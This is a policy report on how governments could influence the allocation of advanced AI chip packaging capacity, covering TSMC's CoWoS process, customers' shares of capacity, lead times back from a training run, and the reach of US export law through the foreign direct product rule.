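# Policy Levers over the Allocation of Advanced Chip Packaging Capacity

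## What advanced packaging is and who controls the capacity

Advanced packaging is the stage of chipmaking in which a manufacturer joins several dies, usually processors and memory, at high wiring density inside one package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a finished wafer. An AI accelerator is a finished, packaged chip for training or running AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) packages most of the world's high-end accelerators, largely with its CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate) process. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that demand for CoWoS has exceeded TSMC's supply since 2023.

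A government that wants to influence who gets AI computing power could license finished chips, regulate the data centres that house them, or regulate packaging. Packaging attracts attention because few plants do it and the most powerful accelerators must pass through one of them before they can be used. How much leverage this gives a government depends on what the plants do, who owns them, and which part of the business the law covers.

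### From wafer to accelerator

The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's B100, B200 and GB200 products, for example, each contain two large compute dies and eight stacks of memory, which TSMC connects with CoWoS, according to the trade publication I-Connect007.

Nvidia designs the compute dies, and TSMC makes their circuits on a silicon wafer. A company that makes circuits on wafers is called a front-end fabricator, or a foundry when it works for outside designers. A different company makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies. AnandTech's *3DFabric* adds that another firm can make the layer that connects the compute dies and the memory. So the packaging line is often the first place where all the parts of an accelerator are brought together.

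That connecting layer is the interposer, a thin sheet of wiring on which processor and memory dies sit side by side. In CoWoS, the interposers start as a separate wafer. Machines place the compute dies and HBM stacks on it, hence "chip on wafer" in the name. The dies bond to the interposer through microbumps, very small solder contacts. The packager then cuts the wafer into units and mounts each one on a package substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the contacts far enough apart for a server board to use. This second joint uses larger contacts called C4 bumps. *PlaceIT* (2025), a paper on arranging dies within a package, describes both joints.

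Testing comes next. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC: We Want OSATs to Expand Their Advanced Packaging Capability*, explains that when a package with many dies fails, engineers often cannot tell whether the package or one of the dies is at fault. At that time, TSMC could only inspect wafers optically before cutting them, and it was working with test equipment makers on ways to check individual dies. Failures at this stage are expensive because the packager has to throw away good silicon along with the bad. They now seem to be rare, with CoWoS yields above 98%, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026).

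The parts of a Blackwell are useless for AI until they are joined. A compute die can multiply numbers very quickly but holds little data, while the parameters of a large model take up many gigabytes. The die has to fetch them from memory again and again, and if the connection is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. The connection's speed depends largely on how many wires fit between processor and memory. *CarbonPATH* (2026), a study of how to design chips from several dies, gives wiring widths of 6 to 10 micrometres for one cheaper kind of package and 2 micrometres for small silicon bridges. The finest CoWoS wiring is less than one micrometre wide. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page lists a 2019 graphics processor with four HBM stacks on an interposer and a memory bandwidth of one terabyte per second. An ordinary circuit board has no room for wiring that dense.

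The other reason AI chips need advanced packaging is their size. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area of the wafer at once, called the reticle limit, and AI chip designers have reached it. They now split a large processor into several dies and connect them in the package so that they work as one. Smaller dies are also more likely to be free of defects. Before packaging, a single Blackwell compute die is only half of a processor and has no HBM attached.

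Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 does not use CoWoS, according to I-Connect007, so a policy that acted only on CoWoS lines would not affect products like it.

### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

TSMC sells several versions of CoWoS, which differ mainly in what the interposer is made of. CoWoS-S, the original version, uses one continuous piece of silicon with very fine wiring and built-in capacitors that steady the power supply. TSMC has made it in volume since 2012. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that silicon interposers are expensive because they have to be large enough to hold every die in the package. TSMC offers CoWoS-S only up to 3.3 times the reticle limit, or about 2,700 square millimetres, and steers customers with larger designs to other versions.

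CoWoS-L is the main one of these. Most of its interposer is a moulded layer with relatively coarse copper wiring, and TSMC embeds small pieces of silicon in it at the places where two dies have to exchange a lot of data. The fine wiring sits only where the design needs it, and TSMC can use the same small bridge in many different products. TSMC's annual report for 2022, when CoWoS-L was still in development, already presented it as a way round the size limit of the silicon interposer. The first version, at 3.5 times the reticle limit, went into volume production in 2024, and TSMC has been enlarging it since. (A third version, CoWoS-R, has the coarse wiring without the bridges.)

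The industry measures CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, so the number of accelerators it can produce depends on interposer size. TSMC's figures imply a reticle area of a little over 800 square millimetres, so an interposer of 3.5 reticles covers nearly 2,900 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most two dozen of these, and in practice fewer, because rectangles leave unused space at the wafer's round edge. As accelerators grow, the same number of wafers makes fewer of them. TrendForce cites this growth in size as one reason the shortage has lasted while TSMC kept adding lines.

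### Foundries, OSATs and the owners of the lines

For most of the history of contract chipmaking, foundries such as TSMC made the silicon, and outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs) packaged it in ceramic or plastic. According to Shilov, this division broke down because advanced packaging needs cleanrooms and tools much like those of a wafer plant, TSMC developed the leading methods and built the lines for them, and customers such as Nvidia preferred to hand over a design and get back a product ready to ship. As a result, TSMC became a large packaging company almost as a by-product of being a foundry.

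OSATs still do some of the work in CoWoS. By 2023 TSMC had qualified two of them, ASE and its subsidiary SPIL, for the substrate end of the process, while keeping the more delicate interposer work for itself. OSATs also have comparable processes of their own but have been slower to expand them. Shilov attributes this mostly to their thinner margins than foundries and to the risk that a packaging error destroys silicon worth far more than the OSAT's fee. The consultancy Yole Group estimates that in 2022, before most of the AI boom, Intel spent about $4 billion on advanced packaging plants, TSMC $3.6 billion and Samsung around $2 billion. It puts capital spending that year at $1.7 billion for ASE Group and $908 million for Amkor, the other large OSAT in this market.

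These five companies own the capacity that matters here. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists all five among its 24 approved "OSAT" companies. The list includes TSMC, which is a foundry, so for this purpose American regulators treat a foundry that packages chips as a packaging company too.

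TSMC's plants are in Taiwan. The company expanded packaging in Chiayi and Tainan in 2025, and the Chiayi site, AP7, is the newest large addition. TrendForce (2025) reported that AP7's second phase was due to start production in 2026 and its first phase in 2027, because builders had found archaeological remains on the first plot. ASE is also Taiwanese, and in May 2026 it announced another plant in Kaohsiung with the circuit-board maker WUS. Amkor is American, but the $1.6 billion advanced packaging plant it opened in 2023 is in Vietnam. Intel, whose rival process is EMIB, has the advantage of manufacturing in the United States, and TrendForce counts it among the beneficiaries of the CoWoS shortage. Samsung, the remaining owner, is South Korean and appears much less in current accounts of who packages AI accelerators.

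Ownership is highly concentrated. The research firm DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packaging and 54.6% in CoWoS-L alone. These forecasts, published in November 2026, come from *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). The percentages are shares of units, and accelerators vary in power, so TSMC's share of total computing power could be higher or lower.

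The same forecast puts demand for TSMC's CoWoS in 2027 at about 2.2 million wafers, or 180,000 a month. By the end of that year, ASE (with SPIL) should have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month in similar processes, and Amkor 20,000. Their combined capacity would equal a little over a third of average monthly demand for TSMC's CoWoS, which is more than the accelerator figures might suggest. But DIGITIMES attributes the surge in OSAT orders to two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, so for now the OSATs relieve TSMC mainly by taking on work other than accelerators.

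### Why wafers from Arizona go to Taiwan

In the autumn of 2025 Nvidia announced that TSMC's new plant in Arizona had made the first American wafers for Blackwell. Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck* describes how the chips on them still had to travel to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use them. TSMC had built wafer production in Arizona first and had no packaging line there. Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, reporting from the groundbreaking of TSMC's fifth Arizona wafer plant, says the company still does all of its advanced packaging in Asia.

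TSMC senior executive Kevin Zhang said in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS and a related stacking technology running in Arizona by 2029, at its first packaging plant outside Taiwan. 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* links that date to the wafer plants, since TSMC apparently wants three of them in full production before the packaging line takes over their output. It also mentions a tariff of at least 15% on chips that return from Taiwan, which gives TSMC an incentive to finish the plant.

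Amkor may get there earlier. It plans to complete a plant in Arizona by mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, and in June 2026 it signed a ten-year agreement with TSMC to expand packaging in the state (Joseph Chen, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*, 2026). SPIL has also announced an Arizona plant. Both companies reportedly intend to build lines for the substrate half of CoWoS, which would let TSMC use more of its own floor space for the interposer half.

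Until those lines open, a Blackwell die made in America depends on a packaging plant in Taiwan as much as a die made in Taiwan does. Subsidizing wafer production in Arizona does not by itself reduce that dependence. Domino Theory argues that money alone may not be enough to move the packaging, because of technical difficulty, differences in working culture and how closely the Taiwanese firms work together.

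### What export law normally controls

Nvidia's dealings with a packaging plant involve a service, a good and a share of capacity, and a government could try to steer any of them. The service is bonding and testing dies that someone else designed. The good is the packaged chip. Capacity means the plant and its tools, along with the packaging slots (shares of a line's future output) that the owner promises to customers.

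The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover commodities, software and technology that someone exports, ships from one foreign country to another, or transfers within a foreign country, but mostly exclude services. BIS used to advise cloud companies that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and doubts that BIS has clear statutory authority for a November 2026 rule that partly departs from that advice.

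By the same reasoning, handing over a finished package can be an export, but bonding a customer's dies for a fee is not. The 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fits this reading because it requires fabricators and OSATs to obtain a licence to export or transfer certain chips, but not to package them. The rules BIS has issued since 2022 on some activities of "U.S. persons" are a partial exception, since they can cover assistance as well as hardware.

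BIS can also influence capacity, but only through the goods that go into it. In 2024 it placed controls on sales to China of equipment for advanced packaging, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It also restricts some design software for combining several dies in one package. These controls can slow the building of new lines in China, but they give BIS no direct say over an existing line in Chiayi. No one needs a licence when TSMC promises next year's slots to one American designer rather than another, because nothing crosses a border. BIS could still make a slot much less valuable by refusing to license the chips that would come out of it.

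A licence requirement means that a company must get permission before it ships a certain item to a certain place, customer or use. Its chances depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application and may well approve it. The review policy can matter more than the requirement itself. For example, BIS required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 accelerator to China in the spring of 2025, then approved such sales that August on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

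The main entry for AI chips on the US control list is 3A090.a, which covers the most powerful data-centre chips. BIS measures their power by total processing performance (TPP), defined as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000. An Nvidia H100 has roughly that TPP, based on The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s.

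The strictest rules concern Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, according to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and many chip rules treat Macau the same way. A data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia, also counts as a restricted customer if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Licence requirements for advanced chips extend well beyond D:5, and already applied to about 40 countries before the rule of November 2026 added more, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

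Packaging can also change which of these rules apply to a die. Foundries were supposed to become suspicious when a die had 50 billion transistors or more. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described how a customer might order a die with slightly fewer, then hire an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the 3A090 threshold. The controlled chip would first exist at the OSAT, after the die had left the foundry.

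## How packaging capacity is divided among customers, and how early

TSMC plans its packaging capacity from customers' forecasts of their needs, then divides the output by negotiation. It does not auction slots, and no government assigns them. Since demand has exceeded supply for years, TSMC's managers in effect decide how many accelerators each chip designer can sell. A government that wanted a different division would have to influence that decision or interfere with its results later, so its options depend heavily on when each step happens.

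### How forecasts become slots

The best public evidence on how TSMC divides packaging capacity comes from its quarterly earnings calls. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said the company collects demand figures from its customers and from its customers' customers, mostly large cloud companies. It compares the total with its own estimate of the market. TSMC also knows its customers' product plans several years ahead, because a designer has to adapt a chip to a particular manufacturing process long before production. TSMC plans continuously, so its forecast for a given year can change several times before the year begins.

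Together, the customers' figures are too high. Wei said he believed each one, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", since chief executives are paid to be aggressive. Wei did not mention that a shortage also gives customers a reason to aim high, because a company that expects to get only part of what it requests can get more by requesting more.

TSMC therefore discounts the total and looks for evidence that someone will use the chips. Wei said the company was checking the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not sit in inventory. By October 2026, TSMC was sending its own teams to American data centres to check construction and electricity supply, according to the transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Wei reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. So TSMC already gathers, for commercial reasons, some of the information a regulator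 would need to follow chips to their users.

TSMC can still move slots between customers after it has made its plan. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC was adjusting its allocation of advanced capacity because large customers had changed their orders. Nvidia and Apple still dominated, but Annapurna, the chip unit of Amazon's cloud business AWS, was getting more capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Wei had said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance wafers between ordinary server processors, graphics processors and custom AI chips. When every line is full, extra slots for one customer usually have to come from another.

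### Prepayments and prices

A customer can make its booking firmer by paying early or committing to buy. In recent years, TSMC's accounts have included money that customers paid to retain capacity, and Nvidia's annual reports list prepaid supply and capacity agreements. The contracts are private and neither company separates packaging from wafers in these figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much CoWoS capacity the payments cover. If a government took slots from a customer that had paid for them, one of the first disputes would probably be over who bears the loss.

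TSMC does not support demand by lending to or investing in the companies that buy its customers' chips. An analyst asked about this in July because some of TSMC's direct customers now do both. Wei answered that TSMC's current model was working well enough without it.

TSMC has raised prices during the long shortage, but Wei said it would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86%. As long as TSMC charges less than the most eager buyers would pay, it cannot allocate capacity by price alone and has to ration it.

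Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, citing TrendForce, says TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5% to 10% in 2027. Customers who want more than their original allocation might have to pay a further premium, which could raise some costs by as much as 25%. TSMC has not confirmed this. If the report is right, an original allocation is valuable for its lower price as well as its certainty.

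Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC's October earnings call as an increasingly open assertion of bargaining power. Wei's tone had changed somewhat since July, when he welcomed competition from Intel's packaging because TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting its customers' growth. In October, he ended his remarks on wafer plants by saying TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. The two statements are compatible because TSMC earns most of its revenue from wafers, so it gains when another company packages wafers that TSMC lacks the capacity to package.

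### Slots are useless without wafers and memory

A customer with a packaging slot also needs compute dies and HBM. Nvidia's Rubin (the successor to Blackwell), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and the other main accelerator families are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected demand on those lines to exceed their nominal capacity in the second half of the year, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. The firm put AI's share of 3-nanometre output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

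Most of the flexibility comes from smartphones. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers used for phones to AI chips would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. But those chips would also need packaging slots and HBM, which takes roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory.

TSMC can plan wafers and packaging together because it sells both. Wei said the company moves investment between them as bottlenecks appear, and sometimes into test equipment, which has also been in short supply. It is not public whether TSMC's contracts tie wafer orders to packaging slots, but in practice a chip designer has to order the two in proportion, or it ends up with dies it cannot package or slots it cannot fill.

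It is hard for a government to reassign packaging slots at short notice, because a die made for Nvidia cannot go into an AMD accelerator. If a regulator gave Nvidia's slots for next month to AMD, Nvidia's dies would pile up and AMD might have nothing ready to package. AMD would need to know several months earlier, before its wafers went into production, and would also need memory to package with the dies.

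### Customers' shares in 2026 and 2027

TSMC does not publish its customers' shares of CoWoS capacity, so all the figures here are analysts' estimates or calculations from them. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DIGITIMES report that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of the total. The article ranks Broadcom and AMD next but gives no figures for them.

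A DIGITIMES forecast published by 聯合新聞網 in November 2026 puts total customer demand at 2.165 million wafers in 2027. The forecast for Broadcom and MediaTek combined is 393,000 wafers. Both companies help Google make its TPUs, and this growth is largely Google's. Nvidia is expected to add about 400,000 wafers in the same year and remain the largest customer.

If Nvidia used 800,000 to 850,000 wafers in 2026, another 400,000 would bring it to 1.2 to 1.25 million in 2027, or 55% to 58% of the total. Broadcom and MediaTek together would have 18%, which leaves about a quarter for AMD, AWS and everyone else. This calculation combines two forecasts made at different times, and DIGITIMES may have revised its 2026 figure between them.

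| Customer | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 800,000–850,000 wafers, more than half (DIGITIMES) | About 400,000 wafers more; 55–58% (calculated) |
| Broadcom | Behind Nvidia, no figure | 393,000 wafers together with MediaTek (DIGITIMES); 18% (calculated) |
| MediaTek | No figure | Included with Broadcom |
| AMD | Behind Nvidia, no figure | Higher use (Morgan Stanley), no figure |
| AWS | No figure | Strong demand (brokerage estimate), no figure |

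*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity to fall in 2027 and AMD's use of CoWoS to rise. The bank attributes this to demand for processors that run AI agents. Some of AMD's CoWoS wafers carry its Venice server processors, so its share of the world's accelerators may not grow in proportion to its share of CoWoS capacity.

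The table also leaves out the companies that train models. Google's chips appear under Broadcom and MediaTek, while Nvidia's wafers end up with cloud companies, AI developers and governments in many countries. TSMC may know a good deal about these users from its data centre checks, but its direct customers decide how to divide the finished chips among them.

### Why the capacity estimates conflict

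TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Managers declined to give a 2026 figure when an analyst asked in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. TSMC expects to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60 to $64 billion on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, but this range does not separate packaging from the rest.

TrendForce puts 2026 capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000, citing the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because TechNews's figure is for the end of the year, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* also makes clear, while TrendForce's may be closer to an average. If capacity grew steadily from 82,000 in January to 130,000 in December, the average would be 106,000.

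The estimates for 2027 are harder to reconcile. A brokerage forecast described in udn's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* is 180,000 wafers a month at the end of the year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000, and TrendForce gives a target of 227,000.

| Period | Wafers a month | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
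| 2026 | Over 106,000 | TrendForce | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | TechNews | AsiaAI.FYI |
| End of 2027 | 180,000 | Brokerage | udn |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk | Chen |
| 2027 (target) | 227,000 | TrendForce | Tom's Hardware |
| End of 2028 | 220,000 | Brokerage | udn |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | TechNews | AsiaAI.FYI |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing targets with expected results. The plans have also been changing quickly. In July TSMC thought it would need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first planned, according to Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC operations executive quoted by Tom's Hardware. The brokerage had recently raised its figure for 2027 from 170,000. Analysts also may not all be counting the same thing, because TSMC can send some CoWoS steps to an OSAT.

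These differences affect how scarce slots will be. Suppose capacity starts 2027 at 130,000 wafers a month and rises steadily. If it reaches 180,000 by December, TSMC can process about 1.86 million wafers over the year, 14% less than the demand DIGITIMES forecasts. If it reaches 227,000, the total is 2.14 million and the shortage nearly disappears. Control over how slots are divided would then matter much less, though customers might respond to the extra capacity by ordering more.

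TSMC's statements do not settle the matter. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in October that the company would work with customers to ensure sufficient CoWoS capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. In July, Wei would not guarantee that the general shortage would end by late 2027. He expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, possibly with a dip before then.

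### Working backwards from a training run

Suppose an AI developer wants to start a four-month training run on 1 July 2028, using new accelerators. The table works backwards from that date. The times for training, installation, server assembly, packaging and wafer fabrication are round numbers that assume the project goes fairly well. Three months to install and test the equipment in a finished building seems reasonable, since xAI said it built its first Memphis cluster of 100,000 Nvidia processors in 122 days in 2024.

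| Step | Time allowed | Dates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 months | July–October 2028 | Assumption |
| Installation in the data centre | 3 months | April–June 2028 | Assumption |
| Server and rack assembly | 2 months | February–March 2028 | Assumption |
| Packaging, then chip testing | 2 months | December 2027–January 2028 | Assumption |
| Wafer fabrication | 4 months | August–November 2027 | Assumption |
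| Slot booking | About a year before packaging | Around December 2026 | Inferred from booking reports |
| Order for packaging tools | 7–9 months for delivery, 3 for installation | December 2026–February 2027 | Chen for delivery; assumption for installation |
| Decision on a new building | 15–20 months before production | April–September 2026 | TSMC's schedule for a wafer plant |

The dates apply to the last chips the cluster needs. A large order takes weeks or months to fill, so its first wafers would start earlier. Testing might also take longer than the table allows. TrendForce figures reported by Tom's Hardware suggest that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and a Rubin chip might take up to seven times as long.

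The booking date is the least certain detail. Zuhair's article shows that customers had claimed most of the 2026 capacity by around the start of that year. TSMC has to plan further ahead. Early in 2026 it gave equipment suppliers a forecast of its needs for all of 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026). It must therefore have had a fairly detailed idea of its customers' 2027 orders a year or more before it would package many of the chips.

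A forecast is easier to change than an order, and in July 2026 the equipment makers were still waiting to hear how TSMC would divide the orders among them. Chen gives tool lead times of at least seven to nine months and says the suppliers feared delivery delays and a price war. Tom's Hardware reports lead times of up to eight months, compared with three to six months before. It adds that TSMC had stopped negotiating and was ordering at existing prices, apparently because it cared more about getting the tools on time.

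Putting up a new building takes longer than adding tools to an existing one. In October 2026 TSMC said it had decided to build another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan and planned to start production there in the first half of 2028, which gives the 15 to 20 months in the table. That is a wafer plant, and a packaging plant could take more or less time. Builders are already working around the clock at nearly all of TSMC's new sites, according to DIGITIMES, so there may be little time left to save. Even so, archaeological finds disrupted the schedule at AP7 in Chiayi. At Amkor's Arizona site, production is due to start at least six months after construction ends, compared with the three months assumed here for adding tools to a building already in use.

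Lead times, often described as "multi-year", depend on how much of the capacity already exists. If the developer's supplier already has slots on a working line, training can start about 11 months after the wafers are started. The total is 17 to 19 months if TSMC first has to order tools for an existing building, and 22 to 27 months if it needs a new building. Only a new manufacturing process takes much longer. Wei said that developing one, preparing the capacity and reaching high volume takes more than five years.

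"Multi-year" therefore fairly describes new plants and processes, but exaggerates for packaging tools. The evidence for multi-year bookings is weaker. Zuhair's headline says that Nvidia has booked TSMC's lines several years ahead, but the article gives figures only for 2026. Nvidia may well have longer agreements, since TSMC plans with its largest customers over several years, but such plans allow changes that a firm order would not.

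### How many wafers a cluster needs

The amount of packaging capacity behind one large cluster is surprisingly small. Assume an accelerator with an interposer of 5.5 times the reticle limit, the largest size TSMC now makes in volume, according to 周, in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. With a reticle area of about 820 square millimetres, the calculation goes as follows:

- Interposer area: 5.5 × 820 ≈ 4,500 square millimetres.
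- Area of a 300-millimetre wafer: π × 150² ≈ 70,700 square millimetres.
- Upper limit from area alone: 70,700 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 15.7 interposers.
- Whole rectangles that fit on the round wafer: about 10, depending on their shape.
- Good packages at a yield of 98%: 10 × 0.98 = 9.8 per wafer.

The DIGITIMES forecast provides a rough check on the figure of 9.8 accelerators per wafer. It projects that TSMC will package 85.8% of 26 million accelerators in 2027, or 22.3 million. Dividing by 2.165 million wafers gives 10.3 per wafer. The two figures are close partly by luck, because some of those wafers carry server processors and accelerators come in many sizes, but the result suggests that 9.8 is about right.

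At 9.8 packages per wafer, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs about 10,200 wafers, and a cluster of 1 million needs about 102,000. The next table converts these wafer counts into days of TSMC's entire CoWoS output.

| Monthly capacity (wafers) | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 106,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 130,000 | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| 180,000 | 1.7 days | 17 days |
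| 227,000 | 1.4 days | 14 days |

No customer gets the entire output. A designer with 55% of a capacity of 180,000 wafers would need about a month to package a million accelerators if it made nothing else.

The result depends more on the interposer's size than on the yield. At 3.5 reticles, the first CoWoS-L size, about 16 interposers fit on a wafer, so a million accelerators need about 64,000 wafers. TSMC plans a version with 14 reticles and up to 20 HBM stacks for 2028. Only three or four would fit on a wafer, so a million accelerators would need 260,000 to 340,000 wafers even at the same yield. That would be five to seven weeks of the capacity the brokerage expects at the end of 2028. But each accelerator would be far more powerful, so a developer would need fewer for the same run.

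### When a rule would have to take effect

To change how slots are divided for the July 2028 run without breaking existing promises, a government would have to act about now, in December 2026. It could still intervene at the wafer stage until August 2027, although the designer might have paid for slots and memory by then. A rule on the export of finished accelerators could take effect as late as January 2028. Once the accelerators are in servers in the country where the developer will use them, a packaging rule can no longer affect that run.

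Waiting gives the government more information. In December 2026, few people outside a company could say which chips it will use for a training run in 2028, or whether the run will happen. By January 2028, the destination of the servers may be clear, but someone will have paid for many accelerators and will lobby hard to receive them.

An order for tools that TSMC places in early 2027 adds capacity for all of its customers, so a government that blocked the order would make accelerators scarcer overall, and TSMC would decide which customers went short. Unless the government also controlled the allocation, a large developer with good supply contracts might start its training run on time while smaller buyers waited.

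Transition periods are risky too. At 130,000 wafers a month and 9.8 packages per wafer, TSMC can package almost 1.3 million accelerators a month. If a government announced a limit four months before it took effect, TSMC could package about 5 million more in that time. Customers could not increase that total much, since the lines are already full, but they could move their most important orders to the front. The limit would not apply to accelerators they already owned.

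### Why a limit on a customer's share barely constrains one run

If a government limited one customer's share of CoWoS capacity to restrain frontier training, that customer could still have enough for several very large clusters. With a cap of 40% of the 2.165 million wafers forecast for 2027, Nvidia would still get 866,000 wafers. That is enough for about 8.5 million accelerators of the size assumed above, or eight clusters of a million with some left over. Even a customer with 5% of the total could package more than a million accelerators in a year.

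The cap would reduce Nvidia's sales, and Nvidia would have to choose which orders to leave unfilled. It could still fill the largest orders first. TSMC would offer the freed slots to AMD, Broadcom or others once those companies had enough wafers and memory to use them. A developer that uses chips from several designers could then replace some of the Nvidia chips it lost with chips from the others. The world's total supply of accelerators might hardly change.

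Developers can also save up accelerators over several years or use a smaller cluster for longer. Ignoring communication delays and failures, 500,000 accelerators running for eight months do as much arithmetic as a million running for four. With 1% of the 2027 wafers, a customer could still package about 212,000 accelerators in a year, and those would take 19 months to do the same amount of arithmetic.

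A shortage makes a training run more expensive, because most developers also need accelerators to serve their users, and a developer with fewer chips gives up more revenue for every month of training. That could delay a run at a company short of money, but a company that considers the next model essential can put training first. To prevent a million-accelerator cluster within one year, a cap would have to hold a single developer below about 4.7% of the 2027 wafers, counting chips obtained from every designer and through every cloud company.

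## How American and Taiwanese law reach packaging plants

American export law covers the accelerators that leave TSMC's plants in Taiwan because TSMC uses American technology to make them. The foreign direct product rule applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or tools. Almost every American lever over packaging depends on this rule. Taiwan has more direct authority over the plants because they are on its territory, but it uses that authority for narrower purposes.

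### The foreign direct product rule

In 2020 BIS expanded an older version of the rule to cover chips that any firm made for Huawei with American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. It added a version for advanced computing chips in 2022. As late as November 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applied that version mainly to chips bound for listed groups of countries, or for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended it in January 2025 to chips going anywhere in the world. BIS never enforced the rest of the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls a major development.

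The current test is in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. For a chip made in Taiwan, it works as follows:

1. The chip, or the board or computer that contains it, must fall under 3A090 or one of a few related entries on the control list.
2. The chip must have one of two links to American technology. It can be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, which includes some chip design software. Or it can come from a plant where a "major component" is itself the product of listed American technology or software.
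3. The exporter must know that the chip is going somewhere in the world, which is always true.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, regardless of where the toolmaker built it. On this wording, one essential tester based on American technology would be enough to meet the test. The test also has no minimum value, and an accelerator with no American parts can still be a direct product of American tools. Under a separate rule, a foreign product that merely contains controlled American parts usually comes under the EAR only if those parts exceed 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations.

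TSMC could escape the rule only if it removed such tools from its lines and its customers stopped using American design software. Neither is realistic for leading chips, and Nvidia's designs would still be American.

The rule makes a chip subject to the EAR, which gives BIS jurisdiction over it, but other parts of the regulations determine which shipments need a licence. For example, an accelerator going from Taiwan to a German company in Germany is under BIS's jurisdiction but normally needs no licence if BIS has approved its designer.

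### When a foundry hands dies to another company

A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. This includes shipments of chips that have never been in the United States. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, whether or not the item moves. For example, a data centre in Japan makes an in-country transfer if it sells its servers to a competitor and leaves them in the same building.

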